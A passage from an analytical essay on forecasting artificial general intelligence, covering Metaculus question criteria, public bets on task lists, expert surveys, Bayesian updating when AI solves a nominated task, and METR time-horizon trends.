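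That count is generous. The question requires a single system, and Mollick named three. GPT-4 scored below 90% on WinoGrande, the question's example of a robust set, so the weaker GPT-3 can have passed only on easier schemas. GPT-4.5 succeeded in five-minute conversations that were mostly small talk, but the Metaculus administrators interpret the Loebner condition as a test by well-informed judges who are trying to unmask the machine. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this condition is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one.

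The models of late 2026 are much stronger, and they could probably do the Winograd schemas and the SAT problems easily. But the SAT condition also requires that a system has trained on fewer than ten SAT exams. Companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check whether a model meets that requirement.

*Montezuma's Revenge* seemed a good choice in 2020 because the player has to explore for a long time between rewards, which gives a program that learns by trial and error little guidance. In 2018, an OpenAI program sometimes found all 24 rooms, but only after far more than 100 hours of play. General models have since finished a Pokémon game and learned the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, so one of them may well be able to find all the rooms within the 100-hour limit. Somebody still has to run that test and announce the result, and companies have little to gain from mastering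 an old Atari game.

The question could still be open in late October 2026, after AI had found the Navier–Stokes proof and proved the Unique Games Conjecture, because research mathematics isn't on the list and so no proof could settle it.

The general question has different obstacles. The best models have averaged above 90% on MMLU since about 2024, and current ones would probably meet the coding condition too, although companies rarely report APPS scores any more. We can't infer from the mathematical results whether a robot can build the car. According to a copy of the criteria on Manifold, one successful demonstration is enough for the Turing test, provided the Metaculus administrators think it was well designed. Judges might still identify a very capable commercial model by asking it for something its makers have trained it to refuse.

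### What the Metaculus dates mean

Metaculus shows the median forecast for each question and the range that contains the middle 50% of the probability. The earliest figures here come from a Metaculus page from February 2025, and the most recent are from 26 October 2026.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | | April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) |
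| 13 October 2025 | August 2027 (March 2026 to March 2031) | October 2033 |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |

The median forecast date for general AI moved three and a half years later in less than eight months, then about three years earlier over the following year, though the conditions stayed the same. It ended up seven months later than in February 2025, despite 20 months of rapid progress. Forecasters may have become more optimistic about AI's abilities while remaining doubtful about the car condition, but the medians don't show which condition they expected to take longest.

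In late October 2026, forecasters on the weak question put a quarter of the probability before 23 September 2026, even though that date had already passed. Some may not have updated their predictions recently. Others may have thought that a system had already met the conditions and that Metaculus would recognise this later. In either case, that part of the forecast has nothing to do with how fast AI will improve.

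A third question on the same page asks how long it will take to get from weakly general AI to superintelligence, and the median answer was 28 months. Counting from September 2027, this gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Adding medians is imprecise, and fewer people answered the third question. Still, expecting AI to surpass people at everything before it becomes general makes sense only if "general AI" means passing four particular tests, one of which requires a robot.

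Some people doubt that passing those tests would be enough to make a system an AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a market on whether its creator will feel comfortable calling the system that settles the general question an AGI. Traders gave a 76% chance that the creator would not, but there were only seven traders, so this is more a handful of opinions than a serious forecast.

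### Bets on lists of tasks

A bet can test a choice of tasks more sharply, because someone who thinks AGI is far off has to name tasks they don't expect AI to do soon. Sceptics have offered several such bets.

In April 2022 a forum post claimed there was a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, responded by offering to bet up to $1,000. They listed seven events and bet at even odds that no more than one would happen by the start of 2026:

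- AI scores above 80% in every MMLU subject.
- AI scores above 90% on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, without a calculator.
- AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS.
- AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- A company trains one model with 10³⁰ calculations or $1 billion of hardware.
- A robot washes dishes and puts them away reliably, at close to human speed.
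- Tesla's self-driving cars make fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Two people accepted. Barnett conceded in March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded that December, two years before the deadline.

Neither concession meant that AGI had arrived. The pair defended the list by describing its tasks as trivial for an AGI-level system, so completing them is at most necessary for AGI, not sufficient. Since only two events had to happen, the easiest two could decide the bet. Language models were improving quickly at multiple-choice questions and competition mathematics, while robots still couldn't reliably wash dishes. GPT-4 could do many kinds of tasks, but it did badly on Hendrycks and colleagues' battery of tests.

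Barnett had said from the start that there was a huge gap between doing well on a handful of benchmarks and transforming the economy. He later called the bet "really bad in hindsight", even for someone with long timelines. He pointed out that random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, and that a score of 80% wouldn't show great competence in any subject. Critics also complained that the odds didn't match the claim in dispute. Someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance needn't think that two of the seven events are more likely than not.

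Two months later, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus challenged Elon Musk, who had said that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000*, explain that Marcus offered $100,000 and other people raised the total to $500,000. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis chose five tasks, of which an AGI would have to manage at least three:

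- Watch a film and explain the characters, their conflicts and their motives.
- Answer similar questions about a novel, going beyond the literal text.
- Work as a competent cook in any kitchen.
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
- Turn any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check.

Musk had not replied when they published the challenge, so no judge has had to rule on the list. AI has since made much progress on at least two of the tasks. It writes very long proofs that Lean can check, and it completes software projects well beyond 10,000 lines, though few human programmers could promise that their own projects of that size had no bugs. If AI also succeeded at the novel task, it could reach the minimum of three without the cooking task.

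Unlike Deep Blue, the systems that do these things are general models, so success at the tasks has come with considerable breadth, but there is still no agreement that AGI is here. Marcus and Wadhwa presented three of the tasks as the least an AGI must do, so Musk would have been betting on a necessary condition, and Marcus could fairly decline to call a system AGI even if it managed three.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

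In December 2024 Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed to bet against Marcus. Their article, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. The list keeps four of the original five tasks and omits cooking because it depends on robots.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
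| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn published proofs into a form a computer can check |

The loser gives money to a charity the winner chooses, $2,000 if Marcus loses and $20,000 if Brundage loses. Someone who cared only about the money would need to be at least 91% sure of winning to take Brundage's side. But both have promised to donate their sums whatever happens, so the bet just decides who chooses the charity.

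The terms deal sensibly with some of the problems that affect the Metaculus questions. A task counts if AI could do it by the deadline with modest resources, which Marcus and Brundage put at roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A task like *Montezuma's Revenge* would count even if nobody had attempted it. Developers can't use a separate system for every task, but they may adapt a system somewhat to each one, since people also need to study screenplays before they write a good one. A panel that both sides accept will judge the results, and may take months to do so.

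Marcus and Brundage agree that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general. This evidence claim is fairly convincing, because it would be surprising if a system could learn new games, write reliable briefs and produce prize-worthy work but do little else. Failure to reach eight would be less informative. Three of the ten tasks are Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries, and Brundage needs at least one of them to win even if AI does the other seven. He would lose the bet if AI could do most people's jobs but wrote only competent novels and made only ordinary discoveries.

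The bet has a little over a year to run. AI may have made the most progress on turning proofs into a form that a computer can check, which is a task from the hardest group. The judges may have to decide whether a result such as Claude's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis is a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. There is no Nobel Prize for mathematics or computer science, and the bet has no rule for comparing a theorem with a discovery in physics or medicine.

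### All tasks by 2047, all jobs by 2116

Lists like these leave out most of what people do. Survey designers can avoid choosing tasks by asking when AI will be able to do all of them. In October 2023, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In a separate question, they asked the same about every occupation.

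The table shows the year by which the combined forecasts reach 50%, along with results from two earlier surveys.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The forecast dates for tasks and for occupations are very hard to reconcile. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as examining patients, planning operations and carrying them out. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do all of the surgeon's tasks, and everyone else's. The date for occupations should then be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier.

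Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both of the survey's definitions include an instruction to think about feasibility, not adoption. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, nevertheless describe the later date as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but suggest that the way they framed the questions may have contributed. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered four jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job may have led them to give a later date for all occupations. Grace and colleagues also gave most questions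 to random subsets of the participants, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that individual researchers contradicted themselves.

Forecasts also depend on the format of the question. Some respondents gave the year by which they thought there was a 50% chance that machines could do every task, and their answers averaged 17 years away. Others gave the chance for several fixed dates, and their forecasts reached 50% after 34 years. The published figure of 2047 combines the two groups. The combined forecast moved by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. That is less than the 17-year difference between the two formats and the 69-year difference between asking about "tasks" and asking about "occupations".

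The 69-year gap may also partly reflect how much respondents thought a list of tasks leaves out of a job, which bears directly on AGI-complete tasks. "Every task" may make people think of things that can be tested one at a time, such as translating a page or proving a theorem, while "surgeon" suggests years of experience, anxious patients and emergencies. Respondents who had these pictures in mind may have doubted that a machine able to do all the tasks they were imagining could do the whole job. The survey can't separate this from an effect of wording, but a forecaster who quotes 2047 as the date for AGI is relying on one interpretation of "every task", and another interpretation might give a date decades later.

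Better definitions would remove only some of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisations with the same data reach very different conclusions about timelines.

### Newer surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with superforecasters, who have done unusually well in past forecasting contests. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports the survey from April and May 2026, defines AGI in more detail than Grace and colleagues did. To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available and outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as paying a person.

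The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. Shortening this to "experts expect AGI by 2050", as news reports could easily do, would leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. If we treat the experts' medians as one person's forecast, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%. The chance of AGI by 2065 is 75% if it happens before 2100, so the overall chance would reach 50% only in the late 2050s.

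| Forecast | Endpoint | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | A company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI ones | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | The four tests for general AI | November 2030 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | At least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at up to five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
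| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

The panel's endpoint is easier to reach than "every task" because it leaves out physical work, lets the system fail at a tenth of the tasks, and allows it to cost more than a person. The panel also answered two and a half years later, after a great deal of progress. Yet its experts gave a slightly later date. They are a different group and may be more cautious, but forecasters who read a long definition may also be reminded how much AGI involves.

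Forecasts of more specific events are easier to check. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the panel's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially in solving one, by 2040. These are famous mathematics problems with a $1 million prize each. The Navier–Stokes proof came less than a year after that report. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured one of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

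Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that most had predicted too little. Superforecasters were furthest off, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This gives some reason to suspect that the groups that underestimated progress have also set their AGI dates too late. But forecasters who underestimated progress in mathematics or software may not have underestimated it for every office job, and nobody can score the AGI forecasts yet.

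### The trade-off in writing resolution criteria

Resolution criteria, the conditions for settling a forecasting question or bet, can be precise or leave room for judgement. Precise criteria let strangers agree on the outcome, but they can go wrong in two directions.

AI can meet a forecast's criteria for AGI without being an AGI, as it did in the Barnett–Besiroglu bet. An AGI could also fail to meet the criteria for reasons unrelated to its ability. For example, the Metaculus question on general AI requires a score of 75% in every MMLU subject. If the answer key were wrong for 30% of the questions in one subject, a system that always gave the right answer would score 70% and fail, while a less capable system that had learned the key's mistakes would pass.

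People who trade on such questions soon learn to read the resolution criteria closely. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* used the Metaculus conditions for weakly general AI, and one trader bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the rule about a unified system. The bet was sensible, but it made the price a poorer measure of AI's general ability. Alexander (2026) complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the resolution criteria of prediction markets constantly catch people out. Other forecasters never read the criteria closely, so a median may combine predictions of several different events.

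Looser criteria can allow a question to be resolved as intended when something unexpected happens, but the outcome then depends on who decides. The same Manifold market also required "industry experts" to agree that weak AGI had arrived. Another trader refused to bet on those terms, saying that people in the industry are biased. Even unbiased experts might disagree, as Chen and colleagues do with Todd, so a forecaster would have to predict which experts the person running the market would believe.

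Letting a panel vote makes the procedure clearer, but forecasters then have to predict the panel's opinion as well as AI's progress. A forecaster might expect a suitable system in 2035 but think most panellists won't acknowledge it until 2040. Votes can also confuse the people who report the results. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each description as the best match. A forecaster who is certain that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 25%, even though they see no chance of a majority choosing it. According to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it revised its report after critics pointed out that it had misinterpreted such answers.

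In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced an agreement under which independent experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until they did so. The announcement named no tests for the experts to apply, so anyone forecasting their verdict would have had to guess who they would be and which tasks they would consider sufficient.

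## How far should one solved task move an AGI forecast?

When an AI system solves a task that people thought would take general intelligence, AI may be more capable than forecasters thought, or the task may need less general ability than they thought. Often both are partly true. Forecasters can use Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities in light of evidence, to work out how far to change each belief.

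### One success, two revisions

Suppose a forecaster gives a company's new system a 10% chance of being an AGI. The forecaster is 80% sure that a certain task needs AGI, meaning that no lesser system can do it. An AGI would certainly solve the task. If the task doesn't need AGI, a lesser system has a 50% chance of solving it. The company then shows that its system has solved the task.

Imagine 1,000 situations like this one:

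- In 100, the system is an AGI and solves the task.
- In 720, the system isn't an AGI and the task needs one, so the system fails.
- In 180, the system isn't an AGI but the task doesn't need one, so the system succeeds in half of them, or 90.

The system succeeds in 190 situations and is an AGI in 100 of them, so the forecaster should raise the probability that it is an AGI from 10% to 53%. The task needs AGI in 80 of the 190 (80% of the 100 in which the system is an AGI), so the forecaster should lower the probability that the task needs AGI from 80% to 42%.

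After a system solves the task, the chance that it is an AGI is p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × (1 − n) × q), where p is the chance that it was an AGI before it solved the task, n is the chance that the task needs AGI, and q is the chance that a lesser system solves a task that doesn't. The table keeps p at 10% and q at 50%.

| Task needs AGI, before the success | System is an AGI, after it | Task needs AGI, after it |
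|---|---|---|
| 80% | 53% | 42% |
| 50% | 31% | 15% |
| 10% | 20% | 2% |

Even someone only 10% sure that the task needed AGI should double their estimated probability that the system is an AGI, because an AGI was certain to solve the task and a lesser system had only a 45% chance.

These figures depend on debatable assumptions. The calculation treats the two beliefs as independent, but they may go together. If one underlying ability governs performance on most tasks, as in Epoch AI's "deep" world, more tasks will need AGI, and AGI may also be closer. The 50% depends on how hard people try. If many companies work on a famous task for years, one will probably find a trick that solves it. If that were certain, the 53% would fall to 36% and the 20% to 11%. An AGI might also fail at a task that doesn't need AGI. If every system, AGI or not, has only a 50% chance at such a task, the three results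 become 50%, 25% and 12%.

### When the solver fails at something easy

Forecasters can usually find out what else the system can do. Suppose an examiner tries to teach it a simple card game and it never learns. If an AGI would fail an ordinary test like this 10% of the time and a lesser system 50% of the time, then among the 190 successful systems, 10 of the 100 AGIs and 45 of the 90 others would fail. The chance that this system is an AGI therefore drops from 53% to 18%. If it then fails an unrelated test with the same failure rates, such as arranging a delivery by phone, the chance drops to 4%.

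The forecaster who began 80% sure that the task needed AGI should now be about 3% sure. People similarly became less sure that chess needed AGI once they saw how little else Deep Blue could do.

The second failure is weaker evidence if it has the same cause as the first, such as poor memory. Either failure may also come from a flaw in how the test was set up. Models did badly on ARC-AGI-3 partly because the official set-up discarded their reasoning between moves, and an AGI tested that way might fail far more than 10% of the time.

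### How often have nominations been right?

The result depends heavily on how sure the forecaster was that the task needed AGI, and the record of past nominations is one guide to how sure to be. Laplace's rule of succession turns a short record into a probability. If s out of n nominations were right, the next one has a (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2) chance of being right. The rule assumes that every possible success rate was equally likely at the start, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

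Chess, Go, translation, Winograd schemas, the five-minute Turing test, ARC-AGI-1, olympiad mathematics and research mathematics make eight nominations. If none of them needed AGI, the rule gives the ninth a chance of 1 in 10. (Chen and colleagues, who think current models are AGIs, would not accept that the more recent ones have failed.)

The rule assumes that each nomination is an independent test of people's judgement, but these eight aren't independent. Experts repeatedly made the mistake of judging a task's difficulty by how hard it is for people, and language models account for several of the successes. If the eight amount to only three independent tests, the rule gives 1 in 5.

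The eight tasks aren't a fair sample either, because AI has solved all of them. If experts have also nominated six tasks as AGI-complete that no system has mastered, the share of correct nominations could be anywhere from 0% to 43% (6 of 14).

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, describes a further bias, which he calls adverse selection. Nobody knows exactly how much intelligence each task takes, so the first impressive tasks that AI masters will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. The candidates solved early are therefore a poor guide to those that have remained unsolved for decades. But the next candidate to be solved will probably also have been easier than it looked compared with the rest, which is a reason for caution about that one too.

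Naming a task in advance removes part of this bias. Suppose there are 100 famous unsolved problems in mathematics, and each has a 5% chance of being unexpectedly easy for AI. AI will then almost certainly (99%) solve at least one of them for that reason, but the chance that a particular problem chosen beforehand is unexpectedly easy is only 5%. Yudkowsky made this kind of argument about the Riemann hypothesis in a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wrote that after earlier proofs, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it, but that the Riemann hypothesis was the one people had most often named in advance as a warning sign.

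That is a good reason to think AI has become very strong at mathematics in general, but it is weaker evidence about other work. Yudkowsky expects the methods to extend to anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, raises the possibility that the methods don't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, in which case AI could solve the hardest problems in those fields but struggle to plan a wedding.

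For a new nomination based only on how hard the task seems, 10% to 20% looks about right. The figure should be higher if someone can explain why narrower methods would fail, and if specialists have tried for years to find one without success.

### The missing update

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who debated Abram, thinks people who watch language models tend to make only one of the two revisions. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he argues that they should also have lowered their estimate of how much general intelligence the models' behaviour requires, and calls this a "missing update".

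Once a system has solved a task, the chance that the task needs AGI can't be higher than the chance that the system is an AGI. Someone who is still 80% sure that fluent conversation needs AGI, but gives a fluent model only a 30% chance of being an AGI, holds contradictory beliefs.

Benson-Tilsen also explains why the revision is easy to miss. When a person says certain things about advanced mathematics, listeners can infer that the person has a feel for the objects involved, would recognise them in a new setting, and could say what would happen if one of their properties changed. Benson-Tilsen argues that this inference fails for language models because developers optimise them for short, easily scored tasks with many examples, while the best signs of understanding take a long time to appear, are hard to score and have few examples.

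If that is right, AI should do best on short tasks with clear scores. Its record in mathematics and software partly fits this prediction. Its results on the Remote Labor Index fit less well, because AI has improved quickly at the index's projects even though they are long and need human evaluators.

### Can repeated downgrading hide progress?

A forecaster can also overdo the second revision. Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024) lists many milestones, from chess to poetry to new proofs, that people stopped treating as signs of intelligence once AI reached them. Each advance tends to look like a mere trick on its own, but together they make it look as though the people who dismissed them kept changing the standard after AI met it.

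The best reply to Benson-Tilsen is to point to the range of tasks one system can do. "It turned out not to need much generality" may be a good explanation of chess, but it is less convincing when the same system also writes software, translates novels and proves theorems, because we then have to explain why one system can do them all.

Asking only whether a system is AGI leaves no room for one that is much more general than its predecessors but still lacks something important. Suppose a new system could be narrow, broad but incomplete, or an AGI, and it solves five very different tasks. A narrow system would have a 1% chance of doing this, a broad but incomplete one 50%, and an AGI 100%. The system then fails to organise a wedding, as would every narrow system, 80% of broad but incomplete ones and 10% of AGIs.

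| | At first | After solving five tasks | After failing at the wedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 60% | 2% | 4% |
| Broad but incomplete | 30% | 59% | 88% |
| AGI | 10% | 39% | 7% |

By the end, the system is less likely to be an AGI than it seemed at first. But the forecaster has also learned that it is almost certainly broad, which was far from clear before, and so should probably expect AGI sooner. Someone who recorded only the last row would think little had changed.

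How the system solved the task helps separate these possibilities. Yudkowsky thought Deep Blue mostly showed that a machine could play chess without techniques that generalize easily. He thought AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, applied fairly general techniques to one game. He also made a version of the missing update, concluding that the brain's general learning ability was less impressive than he had thought. Later that year, AlphaGo Zero, which had a simpler design, reached superhuman strength after three days of playing against itself. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted this as evidence for his side of a debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how AI would develop. It was modest evidence at most, because the method might be only one of many that AGI needs.

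Sceptics who downgrade a task after AI solves it should also take some risk of being wrong. When asked in a comment thread what AGI could do that AI wouldn't do soon, Benson-Tilsen listed inventing many concepts that mathematicians find interesting, doing insightful science alone, and matching current language models with 300 times less data. Benson-Tilsen was reluctant to commit to specific tests, fearing that somebody would satisfy the wording with a trick, such as training a small model on a large one's internal activity, and then complain about moved goalposts. That fear is reasonable, but a sceptic who never names such tasks can explain away any success.

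### Stating the size of the revision beforehand

A forecaster can avoid much of this by deciding in advance how much a success would change their forecast. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, did so in 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, which records his and Yudkowsky's predictions about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano wrote that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

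That moves the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, so he was treating a gold as twice as likely in worlds where transformative AI arrives by 2040 as in worlds where it doesn't. Since the probability-weighted average over both outcomes has to be 25%, he should have gone down to about 23.7% if AI had won no gold by the end of 2025. That drop is small because he already expected a failure.

AI did win gold in 2025, and according to a comment on the post, Christiano confirmed the result. He had said he would revise somewhat less if AI won without being able to solve the hardest problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that a Google model had already solved a medium-hard problem from a similar contest in May. Forecasters who had followed such results should have made most of their revision before the olympiad.

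An unexpected success isn't necessarily strong evidence about AGI. Shortly before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, forecasters on Metaculus expected one in about 2035, according to Mowshowitz. Williams reports that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026. Both groups clearly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. But suppose a proof in 2026 had a 2% chance if AGI arrives by 2035 and a 1% chance if it doesn't. The proof would be very surprising either way, but it would only double the odds of AGI by 2035, raising a 30% probability to 46%.

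### Will there be a fire alarm?

Yudkowsky argues that no event will show that AGI is close, though many people would like to wait for one before acting on AI. His essay draws on an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but in five of eight groups of three, nobody did. Yudkowsky thinks that people fear looking foolish, and that a fire alarm helps mainly because everyone knows everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

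Eliezer Yudkowsky expects AI to produce many signs that AGI is near but no conclusive one, because someone can always argue that the latest task was easier than it looked. We would need to have watched many civilizations develop AI to know that a computer winning at Go means AGI is ten years away. Even a task known to be sufficient for AGI wouldn't give any warning, since a system could master it only once it was an AGI.

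Yudkowsky adds that experts often can't see a breakthrough coming. In 1901, two years before he and his brother flew, Wilbur Wright said that powered flight was fifty years away. Enrico Fermi was 90% sure in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction was impossible with uranium, and three years later he oversaw the first one. These examples show that experts can be wrong when they predict that something is far off, but they don't show that AGI is near, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim that they do. One commenter compared such forecasts to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 appears, so a forecast can be far off without anyone having reasoned badly.

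Katja Grace, who led the survey of 2,778 AI researchers, agrees with about half of the essay. In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), she argues that people rarely wait for an alarm, even in fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was ringing. People usually respond as evidence builds, discussion spreads and a few risk embarrassment by speaking early. Concern about the ozone hole and nuclear weapons grew without any single moment that made it respectable.

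A commenter replied that the slow response to COVID-19 shows how badly this process can work. That seems a fair criticism of relying on it, but Grace also points out that people build fire alarms. A government or company could decide today to take a particular precaution if AI achieves a particular result. It would have to show only that the precaution was worth taking if AI could do the task, not that the task was AGI-complete.

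The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a partial test of the disagreement, but it didn't settle it. Yudkowsky said people had named this result in advance as the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, accepts that timelines are short but finds it reassuring that superhuman research came before AI could act independently across the real world. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, reports that within a week of the proof a fellow researcher told him AI still lacked real creativity because it had never posed a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky predicted this kind of response, although some people did revise their views, as Grace would expect.

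### What an unsolved task shows

An unsolved task doesn't show that AGI is far off unless AGI requires the ability to do it, though people who expect AGI to take decades often point to something AI can't do. By the same reasoning, they are right that a solved task doesn't prove AGI has arrived if no task is known to be sufficient for AGI.

No person or AI has settled whether P equals NP, so an AI could do everything people can and still fail to settle it. Suppose an AGI would have a 2% chance of settling it and a lesser system 1%. If we gave a new system a 10% chance of being an AGI, learning that it had failed would lower that chance to 9.9%. Similarly, the Riemann hypothesis still being unproved in October 2026 should not have reassured anyone about AGI.

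Failing to organise a wedding is much stronger evidence, because many ordinary adults can do it. But it is evidence about the system that failed, and a forecast also needs some reason to think later systems will fail too. Yudkowsky asked a panel of leading AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two tentatively answered. Their suggestions were a robot that unloads a dishwasher without breaking anything and a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which language models achieved in 2019.

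A failure should also move a forecast less when the task is harder. Epoch AI notes that the hardest problem at the 2025 olympiad was so difficult that AI's failure to solve it ruled out only extremely rapid progress. Failing one of the easiest problems would have been far more informative, because forecasters expected AI to solve those.

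## How confident can a forecast be without knowing which abilities suffice?

Forecasters who can't name a sufficient task often extend a trend instead. They measure how fast AI is improving at something and estimate when it will be good enough. But they don't know how far along the trend AGI lies, or whether the trend measures what AGI needs. While progress is fast, a mistake about the distance matters less than most people would guess, but a mistake about what AGI needs can make the forecast wrong by any number of years.

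METR's time horizon is probably the trend forecasters use most. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

### What a time horizon measures

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

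For example, a model might succeed at 90% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 10% of 64-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is eight hours, and its 80% horizon is about two hours.

The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it, and agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed. The chance of success also varies among tasks at the horizon, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

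The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time of that horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues had reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 110 days (3.6 months).

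That is a tenfold increase every year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 figures, had already found growth at about that rate. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizeable share of companies' computing power, but METR's November figures don't show one yet.

Long horizons are difficult to measure. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. By May, it was still warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. New tasks also require a lot of labor, since having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours takes 3,200 hours of skilled work.

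Forecasters have struggled with this noise. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the best horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. A month later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that the January forecast had been much too low and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. METR's November estimate of 27 hours is much closer to the January forecast, but the comparison isn't exact because the estimate comes from a harder set of tasks.

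### How much does the threshold matter?

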